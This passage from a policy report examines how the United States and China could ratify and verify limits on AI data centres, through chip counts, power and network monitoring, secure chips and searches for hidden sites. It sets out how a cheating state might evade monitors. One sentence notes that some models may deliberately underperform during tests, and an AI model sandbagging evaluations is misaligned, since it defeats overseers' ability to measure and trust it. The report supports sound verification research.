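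These governments could also make an agreement harder to enforce by hosting companies that wanted to escape it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare control of AI infrastructure with the power of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argue that even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could give a country leverage if it could credibly take that share offline. But most of the host countries cannot make advanced chips, and data centre operators replace their equipment every three to six years. If the chip-making countries stopped deliveries, the host countries' data centres would become less useful over time. The two great powers would therefore also need the agreement of Taiwan and South Korea, which host advanced chip factories, and of Japan and the Netherlands, which make the equipment for them.

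### A coalition of democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to bring many of these countries into a loose network of democracies. Members would pool sites, electricity, capital and chip-making. The Gulf states would be partners without becoming the main location. The plan would give allies a share of the industry and keep them from making their own arrangements with China or with one another.

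Phillips-Robins and colleagues want to keep democracies ahead of China, which is an alternative to joint control. They argue that a close race would tempt democracies to cut corners on safety, and that authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures. They believe a clear lead would leave more room for oversight. They call for a shift in relative progress rather than faster building overall, but much of their advice is about getting data centres running sooner. If China responded by building faster, the lead might not grow at all.

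Supporters of joint control could use the same coalition as leverage. Its members would hold most of the world's AI chips and many of the factories and machines needed to make more. They could offer China access to some of these if it accepted limits, or threaten to withhold access. The members would also share rules for reporting AI incidents, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend, and a wider agreement could adopt those rules. Countries that might reject a deal between two powers would already have had a say.

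The coalition could lead to joint control only if members were willing to give up some of the data centre capacity they had joined to obtain. Each new data centre would bring a member tax revenue and jobs, so members would lose more from a later freeze. Beijing might also see the coalition as an attempt to contain China. Unless members agree early that their capacity is negotiable, the coalition is more likely to replace joint control than to lead to it.

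### The companies

Large American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. That is about 2% of US GDP. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that capital spending at the five largest companies is on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. To keep spending at that rate, they will need to borrow or use savings, and they are counting on future growth in AI revenue to pay for it.

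In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Shutting it down for a year would therefore cost over $2 billion in revenue, while the chips went out of date. Delaying a site that hasn't opened costs much less, about $550 million a year out of a lifetime value of $10 billion, partly because the chips usually arrive last.

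A freeze on new sites could benefit companies that already own many chips, because they could charge more for computing power if demand kept growing. In the same model, a 5% rise in revenue adds 8.5% to a site's value, which more than offsets the loss from a year's delay. Nvidia and the firms that build data centres would lose most of their sales, and developers that rent computing power would face higher prices. A freeze would therefore divide the industry more than a shutdown, which would hurt nearly all of it.

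Some AI developers now ask for a slower pace. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and researchers to its rivals, and a limit that binds everyone removes that risk. But a company that asks for a slower pace may still want very high limits, and asking does not commit it to admitting Chinese inspectors.

Others in the industry are spending money to prevent strict rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among those backing Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Many politicians will also hesitate to stop a data-centre boom that is now a leading source of growth in American private investment.

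### Ratification

The United States can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators present consent, so 34 can block it when all 100 vote. Neither party is likely to have enough seats to approve a treaty alone. The Senate approved New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, by 71 votes to 26 in 2010. In 1999 it rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48.

A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement. Congress may approve one by ordinary legislation, as it did in 1972 for the first limits on American and Soviet strategic missiles. This takes a majority in both houses and, in practice, most laws need 60 votes in the Senate. Without Congress, a president can promise only what the constitution and existing laws already allow. That could include sharing information, changing export rules or opening government-run sites to inspectors. It would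 not include funding a new inspectorate, and probably not ordering lawful private data centres to close. Even for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Senate had approved, Congress had to pass a separate law on how inspectors could enter private plants.

Another obstacle is a 1961 law that forbids a president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested whether AI data centres count as armaments. Opponents of an agreement would surely argue that they do, because both governments expect AI to do so much military work.

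In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. The Communist Party controls the committee, so Beijing could ratify an agreement quickly once the leadership had decided, but it might doubt that Washington would keep one. An executive agreement is binding under international law, yet the next American president can withdraw from it. In 2018 President Trump left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which President Obama had made without a Senate vote. A treaty offers only a little more security, since presidents have also left arms treaties without asking the Senate. Trump left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights over members' territory, in 2020. If Congress wrote the limits on data centres into American law, they would remain in force at home until Congress repealed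 them, even if a president left the agreement.

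## Could inspectors verify how a declared data centre is used?

After ratifying an agreement, each of the two governments would need to check what the other's data centres were doing. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the owner of a declared site with 100,000 H100s states that the chips only run an existing chatbot. If that were false, the site could exceed the limit in three days. Inspectors with access could confirm the number of chips with existing methods. It is still a research problem to prove what those chips compute when the owner may have a state's help in hiding it.

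### What the owner declares

Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' task into four questions:

- Did the chips really do the work that the owner declared?
- Does that work follow the rules?
- Did the same chips do anything else?
- Does the country have chips that it has not declared?

Hidden sites are a separate problem, but the other three questions arise at the example site. A cheat will exploit whichever question inspectors answer least reliably. Small violations can also add up, for example when an owner combines a little undeclared work at a known site with a small hidden cluster. Baker and colleagues suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check at, say, half the overall limit.

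Owners would declare which chips they have and what they use them for. The records of use are far more sensitive than the list of chips, because they include model weights, code, training data and customers' messages. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to test these records without reading them.

The inspectors' work resembles bookkeeping. They calculate how much computing the site could have done, subtract the work they have verified, and ask whether the remainder could hide a banned run. In a year the example site can perform:

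100,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 0.8% of the site's computing, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of it to rule out such a run. They would have to account for more than 99.9% under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but could leave three-quarters unexplained under Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. A higher limit makes it easier to check declared sites as well as to find hidden ones.

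### Counting the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart (2024), describes a low-tech method that governments could use immediately. Inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They need to check only a random sample of the chips. If 1% of the chips on the owner's list were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Baker and colleagues would add visits during construction to look for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do.

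Such visits take a lot of labour, and Ansari points out that they can't provide continuous monitoring. He also notes that the strictest proposed level of AI audit would involve short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and monitoring for active deception, but the researchers who proposed it did not consider it feasible yet.

Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send each chip a signal and time the reply, which shows the maximum distance the chip could be from each server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think this method probably needs more secure chips. Even if inspectors counted every chip correctly, they would learn only what the site could do.

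### Measuring the power supply

During training, the chips usually calculate together, exchange results and start again about once a second, and their power use rises and falls with each step. A chatbot's power use is less regular because the mix of customers' requests keeps changing. Inspectors could measure this difference from outside the chips, without reading any of the owner's data.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They recorded its current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. In three of the four cases, a detector that had learned from other disguises, but not the one being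 tested, caught at least 99% of the training.

An operator may disguise banned training in a way that nobody has anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, therefore built a monitor that is trained only on permitted work and flags anything else. On one H200 GPU, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained banned training, including training under five disguises. It also detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary work, typically within three seconds.

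The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if that frequency were typical, 100,000 monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The method also relies on a recording of the permitted work, and if the owner corrupts it, the monitor can miss hidden training without showing any sign of failure. Inspectors can test the monitor by running some known training, but Kimpson found that this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

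A single power meter for the whole site would be simpler to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, found that two readings a second were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs that the operator didn't try to hide. False alarms occurred in 1% of five-minute observations, or about three times a day. Of the eight ways they tested to hide a run, the most effective hid the run in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, however, at least 87% of these runs were still detectable, with a much lower rate of false alarms. In small-scale tests, this method also roughly doubled to quadrupled the compute needed to train a model to the same standard.

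These results come from simulated data, and other work with a similar rhythm can trigger a false alarm. The simulated training run also accounted for at least 90% of the AI work's peak power. Such a meter might catch the example site if it stopped its declared work and trained at full speed. The study doesn't show that the meter would detect a training run on only 1,000 of the site's 100,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 289 days.

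### Recording traffic and re-running work

To find smaller violations, inspectors need to know what the chips are processing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device for the cables that connect a data centre with the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all data entering or leaving the site.
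2. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the owner stores the data.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the owner sends the matching data to a secure computing cluster.
4. The cluster repeats the calculations and checks that they give the declared results.

The owner couldn't substitute different data later because its hash wouldn't match. If the owner had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic the site handled. The owner could also watch the line carrying the hashes to make sure nothing else reached the inspectors. Neither side would therefore have to trust a processor made by the other.

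The device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. It would not prevent secret training inside the building, but it would make the results hard to send out. Guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a portable drive.

Taps on the connections between chips would detect secret work more directly, but Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced, proprietary networking hardware. Precise monitoring might also require making and installing a device for every AI chip, which would mean millions of devices.

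To check a declared training run, inspectors would repeat random segments and compare the results with the owner's records. But an owner might be able to fake records of training that never took place, and countering such fakes takes further tests. AI calculations also don't always give exactly the same answer twice, and a cheat could hide information in the variation.

Both sides would also have to trust the computers that do the checking. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own computers and compare the results. If the results differed, the parties would know that something was wrong, though not necessarily who was at fault. The plan's other safeguards include cutting the site off from outside networks and wiping the chips' memory.

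Another option is to make large training runs impractical. Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering questions in text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* support the idea that such limits can hinder training while allowing inference. The company Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits the connections of a tray of chips. A group of 128 H100s would need about six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, but it could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than eight months.

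### Checks built into the chips

In principle, a chip can keep the most precise record of its own work. Baker and colleagues describe how secure boot, which allows a chip to run only approved system software, could make this possible. That software would make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the job used. It could also block banned jobs.

Today's chips may not be secure enough for inspectors to rely on. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 flaws in security features from Intel and AMD. Many hardware flaws cannot be repaired after manufacture. At $30,000 a chip, replacing every H100 at the example site would cost $3 billion. A government would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or made.

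One compromise is a separate secure processor attached to each AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. Its enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

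Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the technical body would coordinate the re-running of declared work for its continuous checks. It could also restrict the numerical precision of the chips' calculations to separate AI from other uses.

The inspectors would need unusual skills. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, calls for a new inspectorate because AI changes every 6 to 24 months and the inspection rules would need constant revision. It also warns against copying the international chemical weapons inspectorate's seven-year limit on employment, which causes a loss of experienced staff.

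Staff at the data centre and the AI developer are another source of evidence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. Anonymity and financial rewards could encourage them to report violations. Interviews might expose people who had agreed to lie but couldn't keep their stories consistent.

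Nobody knows how well such programmes would work. A state could give the secret work to a small group of loyal people and keep them under surveillance. It may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

### What each layer catches if another fails

Baker and colleagues arrange these methods in six layers. Each could eventually verify compliance on its own, and together they would provide backup. At the example site they might work like this:

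| Layer | What it could reveal | How a cheat might defeat it | What could still expose the cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code, data and models that each chip used | Use a flaw in the chip to forge its records | Taps and sensors outside the chip |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Keep secret work away from the tapped cables | Higher power use than the declared work needs |
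| Power meters and other sensors | Computing missing from the declaration | Keep the secret work within the margin of error | Chip records or taps |
| Whistleblowers | Violations that staff choose to report | Use a small, loyal team | Interviews and technical checks |
| Interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Rehearse a false story | Whistleblowers and intelligence |
| National intelligence | Secret plans and messages | Use strong counter-intelligence | Inspectors and sensors at the site |

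The human layers of verification also protect the technical ones. For example, a state that wanted to build a secret flaw into a chip would need engineers, who could later reveal it.

If three independent layers each caught a violation half the time, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But the layers are not completely independent, because the taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse their data. One successful attack on those computers could disable both. Most of the layers also need the host government's cooperation. If it expelled the inspectors and removed their equipment, the other side would have to rely mainly on intelligence. The expulsion would at least be a warning, and a treaty could treat it as a violation.

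### How long would it take?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report, that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computing. They think states could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They assume that algorithms may improve quickly, developers can spread training over many small sites, and treaties may cover even secret military uses. They propose putting simple monitoring hardware in ordinary data centres and analysing the records in a special data centre that both sides have checked and trust.

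Scher and Thiergart also think verification is feasible, even if governments need it very soon, but they say most of the methods they examined require years of research first. The secure processor for existing chips is an exception. Baker and colleagues give no overall date but list the problems researchers must solve. Engineers would build and test devices in pilot programmes, and expert hackers would then try to defeat them before factories mass-produced them.

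All three reports agree that no verification system is ready for governments to use. They are more confident that one is possible than that it would be ready in time, and their timetables assume serious work that governments may not have started. Baker and colleagues found that most of the problems on their list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on secure devices attached to chips, and announced that they expected to provide $2 million to $10 million for this and related hardware in 2025.

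Since then, Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson have tested real chips, and Amodo Design has built a working prototype. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports growing interest in small demonstrations of network taps because engineers can build realistic ones from ordinary components. However, monitoring one chip is much easier than monitoring 100,000 whose owner has months to look for a weakness.

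Better verification methods could also make negotiations easier. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could give the two countries more scope to cooperate on cross-border risks. But governments may hesitate to pay for verification until they expect a deal, and to negotiate a deal until they know they can verify it.

### When inspection looks like espionage

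A large data centre may hold model weights worth billions of dollars, private messages from millions of customers and military work. Each government would worry that the other's inspectors had come to steal secrets or find targets for sabotage. The monitoring equipment could contain a hidden transmitter. Harack and colleagues consider this conflict between transparency and security the central political problem for some of the agreements they examined.

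Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, published designs for the equipment, which experts from both sides have examined. The owner could scan every device and take a few apart. The inspectors would seal the devices and check random samples for tampering.

Protecting the data is more complicated. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, describes the basic method, in which one side runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, with proof that it used the right program and data. For instance, a program might test whether a model can help design a weapon and reveal only whether the model passed.

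Such a test result contains very little information. If each test revealed one bit, an inspector would need about eight trillion tests to copy a one-terabyte model. But a valuable idea about how to train a model might fit in a sentence, so an inspector who saw the code could remember it. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI systems might eventually do some of the inspection, because inspectors could wipe the systems' memory afterwards, but caution that such systems may not be reliable enough yet.

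Some AI chips already have a feature, Confidential Computing, meant to run programs in this way. The UK AI Security Institute used it to test models confidentially in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The pilot is encouraging for cooperation between partners, but Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing.

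Another remedy relies on physical security. The inspectors' side would supply and run the computers in a secure room, so it could trust the results. The owner's side would control everything around the room, search people as they left and block radio signals. Both sides already know how to guard a building, but they have not yet agreed on a design for this one. Harack and colleagues also consider putting the shared data centre on neutral ground. That might reassure the inspectors, but the owner would have to send its secrets abroad.

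The parties could also treat military work differently. Scher and colleagues would adjust the verification methods to each site's national security sensitivity. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places where possible, so that inspectors have less reason to enter them. But if military sites were fully exempt, a government could move a banned training run into one.

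Encryption creates a further conflict, because it can protect a model from thieves but also make it harder to inspect. Network taps work only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors' analysis system can obtain the keys. According to Cankaya, the strictest security standards for AI companies may require encryption that interferes with the taps. His team has discussed ways around this.

### People in place of technology

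Scher and Thiergart argue that governments don't have to wait for all these methods, because more physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips if they lack the technology to verify the chips' location, and examine cables if they lack software to confirm that a network is isolated. When nothing else is good enough, they can make sure the chips have no power.

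The drawback is that governments would have to accept the most intrusive inspections at the beginning, when they trusted each other least. An early agreement would need foreign inspectors in the building every day, cameras over the racks and perhaps direct access to computer code, whereas a mature system might need only sealed devices and occasional visits to the example site.

MIRI would accept more intrusive inspections now rather than wait for technology that makes them less intrusive. A government that expects dangerous AI to take longer might prefer to develop that technology first and negotiate inspections later, provided that large data centres still mattered by then.

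### Checking how people use a permitted model

The inspectors described so far are looking for a banned training run, which is easier to detect because it needs a lot of chips or a lot of time. Checking how people use an existing model is harder, because the work may occupy only a few chips. Ten chips would be 0.01% of the example site, while a banned run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 0.8% of the site's computing for a year.

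Power meters can't help much with monitoring small-scale use, because asking a model to write a cyberattack may use the same amount of electricity as asking it to fix a website. Baker and colleagues think chip records and network taps might provide enough detail, but they don't expect sensors or staff interviews to be reliable for this purpose.

Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking every copy of a model by storing its weights in a few secure data centres and monitoring those centres closely. This would not work for weights that are already public or stolen.

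Even with every copy under control, inspectors would need a test for harmful use. Cankaya's system is meant to identify each calculation a model performs, along with the hardware and time, and could check that a site runs only approved models. Deciding whether the answers were acceptable is harder. An automatic filter could look for dangerous requests, but developers are still learning how to test models well, and some models may deliberately perform worse during a test. A rule that allows only certain models at a site is easier to verify than a ban on using them for cyberattacks, because a request to find a flaw in a program could come from an attacker or from the engineer who has to fix it.

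## Could a hidden data centre be found?

Inspectors at declared data centres can't stop a government from training a banned model on hidden capacity, meaning AI chips or data centres outside an agreement's monitoring. A country might have failed to declare chips it owned when it signed, or secretly obtained more afterwards.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. This gives governments three tasks: to prevent misuse of the chips in monitored data centres, to make sure every new chip goes to one, and to find the existing chips that nobody declared. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding undeclared chips fails first as training becomes cheaper and an agreement has to cover smaller sites.

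In monitored data centres, inspectors watch each chip, so a lower threshold makes their work more expensive but still possible. If monitoring fails, they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few companies supply them. Only three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. As a last resort, governments could halt production, since a secret factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build today. The search for undeclared chips has no such fallback, and smaller sites are harder to find because they give weaker signals and resemble more ordinary buildings.

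This ranking describes how each task changes as the threshold falls, not how hard each one is now. Koopmanschap and Barten can treat monitoring running chips as manageable only because inspectors could always switch the chips off. They also leave out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

If no new chips escape control, governments need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins, because after that the hidden stock can only shrink as chips fail.

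### What satellites can see

Ten thousand H100s give off about 10 megawatts of heat. Operators typically remove it with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building needs only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A hundred H100s and their equipment fit in a 12-metre container.

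Joshua Clymer tested how well software can recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, his classifier found every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts. It missed all four of the smaller sites, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single analysis, and they accept that more effort, or the secret methods of intelligence agencies, might reveal smaller sites. Four missed sites are too few to establish where detection becomes impossible. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't report how many large sites Clymer tested or how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data centre. If it wrongly flagged even one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false alarms, and someone would have to investigate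 each one.

Very large sites are hard to miss. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal satellite image of a Bitcoin-mining centre in Rockdale, Texas, a town whose largest mine draws 700 megawatts. But heat is an ambiguous clue, because Bitcoin mines give it off as well as AI data centres. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use a lot of electricity day and night.

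Electricity records have the same limitation. Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues' detection rates are for a meter at a known data centre, and searching a whole country's records is much harder. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, but it probably misses many in China. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about 100 H100s.

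*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) separates methods that a government can use alone from those that need the suspected country's consent or the cooperation of chip manufacturers. Satellites need no permission, but aircraft need access to airspace, electricity records need the cooperation of utilities, and inspectors need to enter the building. A government hiding a data centre would probably refuse all three, so an agreement would have to grant these rights in advance and treat a refusal as a violation.

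### Following the chips

Most successful searches so far have begun with documents. Epoch AI looks for permits, company statements and other texts that reveal an address, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Older images show when workers cleared the land and put on the roof. This method works well for companies that build openly and announce their plans to investors.

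By November 2025, Epoch AI had located sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Koopmanschap and Barten give this as 15% of 20.2 million chips, a total that matches Epoch AI's count of the world's compute in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 2026 list covers roughly 45%, so the lower figure mostly reflected how much a small research group had covered by then. Neither figure shows how well a search would work against a government hiding a site. China is also harder to search from public sources. In an earlier survey of AI clusters, Epoch AI described its coverage of Chinese companies as particularly poor.

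The chips' owners are easier to identify. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to individual companies. It assigns about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China.

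Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The largest cluster is probably smaller, because one party is unlikely to hold all the missing chips. But it could be larger, since investigators may know who owns a chip without knowing where it is, and a known owner might declare only some of its chips.

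Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for buildings. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide each cluster of 5,000. Baker and colleagues suggest also using the records of companies that supply other specialised data-centre equipment. They suggest choosing which sites to inspect with the help of satellite images and public reports. Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet, because for the millions already sold, governments would have to reconstruct years of sales and resales, some of them illegal.

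Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to find most sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if the owner makes no effort to hide them. If the owner does try, they say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They stress that this range is very uncertain because there is little research on deliberate concealment.

### What 10,000 hidden chips could do

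At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second. They would reach the lowest and highest of the proposed bans on training in:

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250 million seconds, or about eight years

The table extends this to other sizes and adds Koopmanschap and Barten's view of whether satellites would reveal the site.

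| H100s at the hidden site | Visible to satellites, if nobody hides it? | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 289 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Unlikely | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Yes | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

Over a year, a violator would need about 80 H100s to break a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, 800 at 10²⁵, and 80,000 at 10²⁷. Only the 80,000-chip cluster is large enough for satellites to detect with any confidence. The strictest treaties therefore depend almost entirely on chip tracing and whistleblowers.

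If the limit were high, a hidden site could do useful work without breaking the ban. In one year, 10,000 H100s could train a model with six times the compute used to train GPT-4. The same chips could also run a stolen or publicly available model.

### How much hidden capacity is too much?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to put their AI chips in data centres that both can audit. The group asks whether a country that cheated could win with its hidden chips. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, partly through customer records.

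The remaining 1.5% could still be a lot of computing power. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the group's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. This 80% range assumes that both governments act competently. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds some of them later. If all of them could work on one training run, they would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days, which would defeat even the most permissive ban.

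The AI Futures Project cares more about breakout time, which is how long a party that starts cheating would need to gain an advantage others could not reverse. Alexander reports an estimate of more than a decade for the hidden 1.5%. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast on Plan A, explain that the monitored data centres would keep growing and training better models under the plan, and a hidden project couldn't keep pace. But under a complete halt, the same hidden chips could slowly produce the most capable model in the world.

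Letting the monitored data centres grow creates another danger. If the agreement collapsed, both governments could quickly redirect the extra chips to the research it had restrained. *Additional research for Plan A* mentions this objection from Tom Davidson, who calls the chips "dry tinder". A cap on chips would leave fewer to redirect, but any hidden chips would then be a larger share of the total.

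These estimates deserve caution. The plan's developers say that they disagreed about covert projects while writing it and remain substantially uncertain. Alexander contributed to the plan, so his account isn't an independent check. Even with a precise estimate, governments would still have to decide how much risk to accept. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on security policy, each side's position on inspections in the nuclear test-ban talks reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty was acceptable.

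### Training gets cheaper

As algorithms improve, a hidden site of fixed size becomes more useful each year. For example, 10,000 H100s would currently need eight years to train a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP. If better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of eight, the same chips could train an equally capable model in one year.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares four estimates of how fast this happens. Ho and colleagues made another in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) by looking for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The last column of the table shows the result of applying each rate to the example.

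| What researchers measured | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Time until 10,000 H100s could train the model in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.8 years (1.1 to 4.8) |
| Compute for training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 | 2.1 years (1.1 to 3.6) |
| Compute for training image-recognition models | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 | 2.2 years (1 to 6.2) |
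| Direct comparison of models with similar abilities | 10 times (median) | 2 to 400 | 11 months (4 months to 3 years) |
| Only the gains that do not depend on the size of the run | 1.09 times | Not given | 23 years |

Three of the central estimates are about two years, but they measure different things. The first concerns the price of running models, covers only a few open models over a short period, and may not apply to training. Ho and colleagues consider their direct comparison quite unreliable because they had little data.

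The 23-year figure comes from a disagreement about what caused past progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the gains grow with the size of the training run. The switch from an older design to the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress it measured, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware.

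New algorithms benefit runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP less than larger ones, but this would do little to help control, because such runs are a hundred million times smaller than the threshold in the strictest proposed ban. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could carry out runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more, where the gains are much larger. The finding also makes forecasts less reliable. If one invention produced most of the past progress, the next few years could bring very little progress or another sudden jump.

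Better hardware will also make hidden data centres more capable, because satellites detect heat and buildings, and more efficient chips do more work for the same heat. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, 10 megawatts can run nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Clymer's 10-megawatt limit will therefore correspond to more compute as chips improve.

### Training across several sites

Companies can also divide a training run among several data centres. In one common method, each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their updates to the model. Each site can then be smaller, which makes a search that relies on size less effective. The model still needs at least as much compute in total, and slow connections between sites usually waste some of it.

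More sites also mean more people, deliveries and buildings that could reveal the project. If a project used ten sites and investigators had an independent 20% chance of finding each one, they would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. With a 5% chance for each site, that would fall to 40%. Splitting a project therefore helps hide it only if the smaller sites are much harder to find.

In *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), MIRI announced a stricter registration rule for its draft treaty to counter this threat, and argued that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. This conclusion depends partly on governments having found most of the world's chips at the start. MIRI published this summary before the full research, so outside experts could not yet check its calculations.

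### How long could control last?

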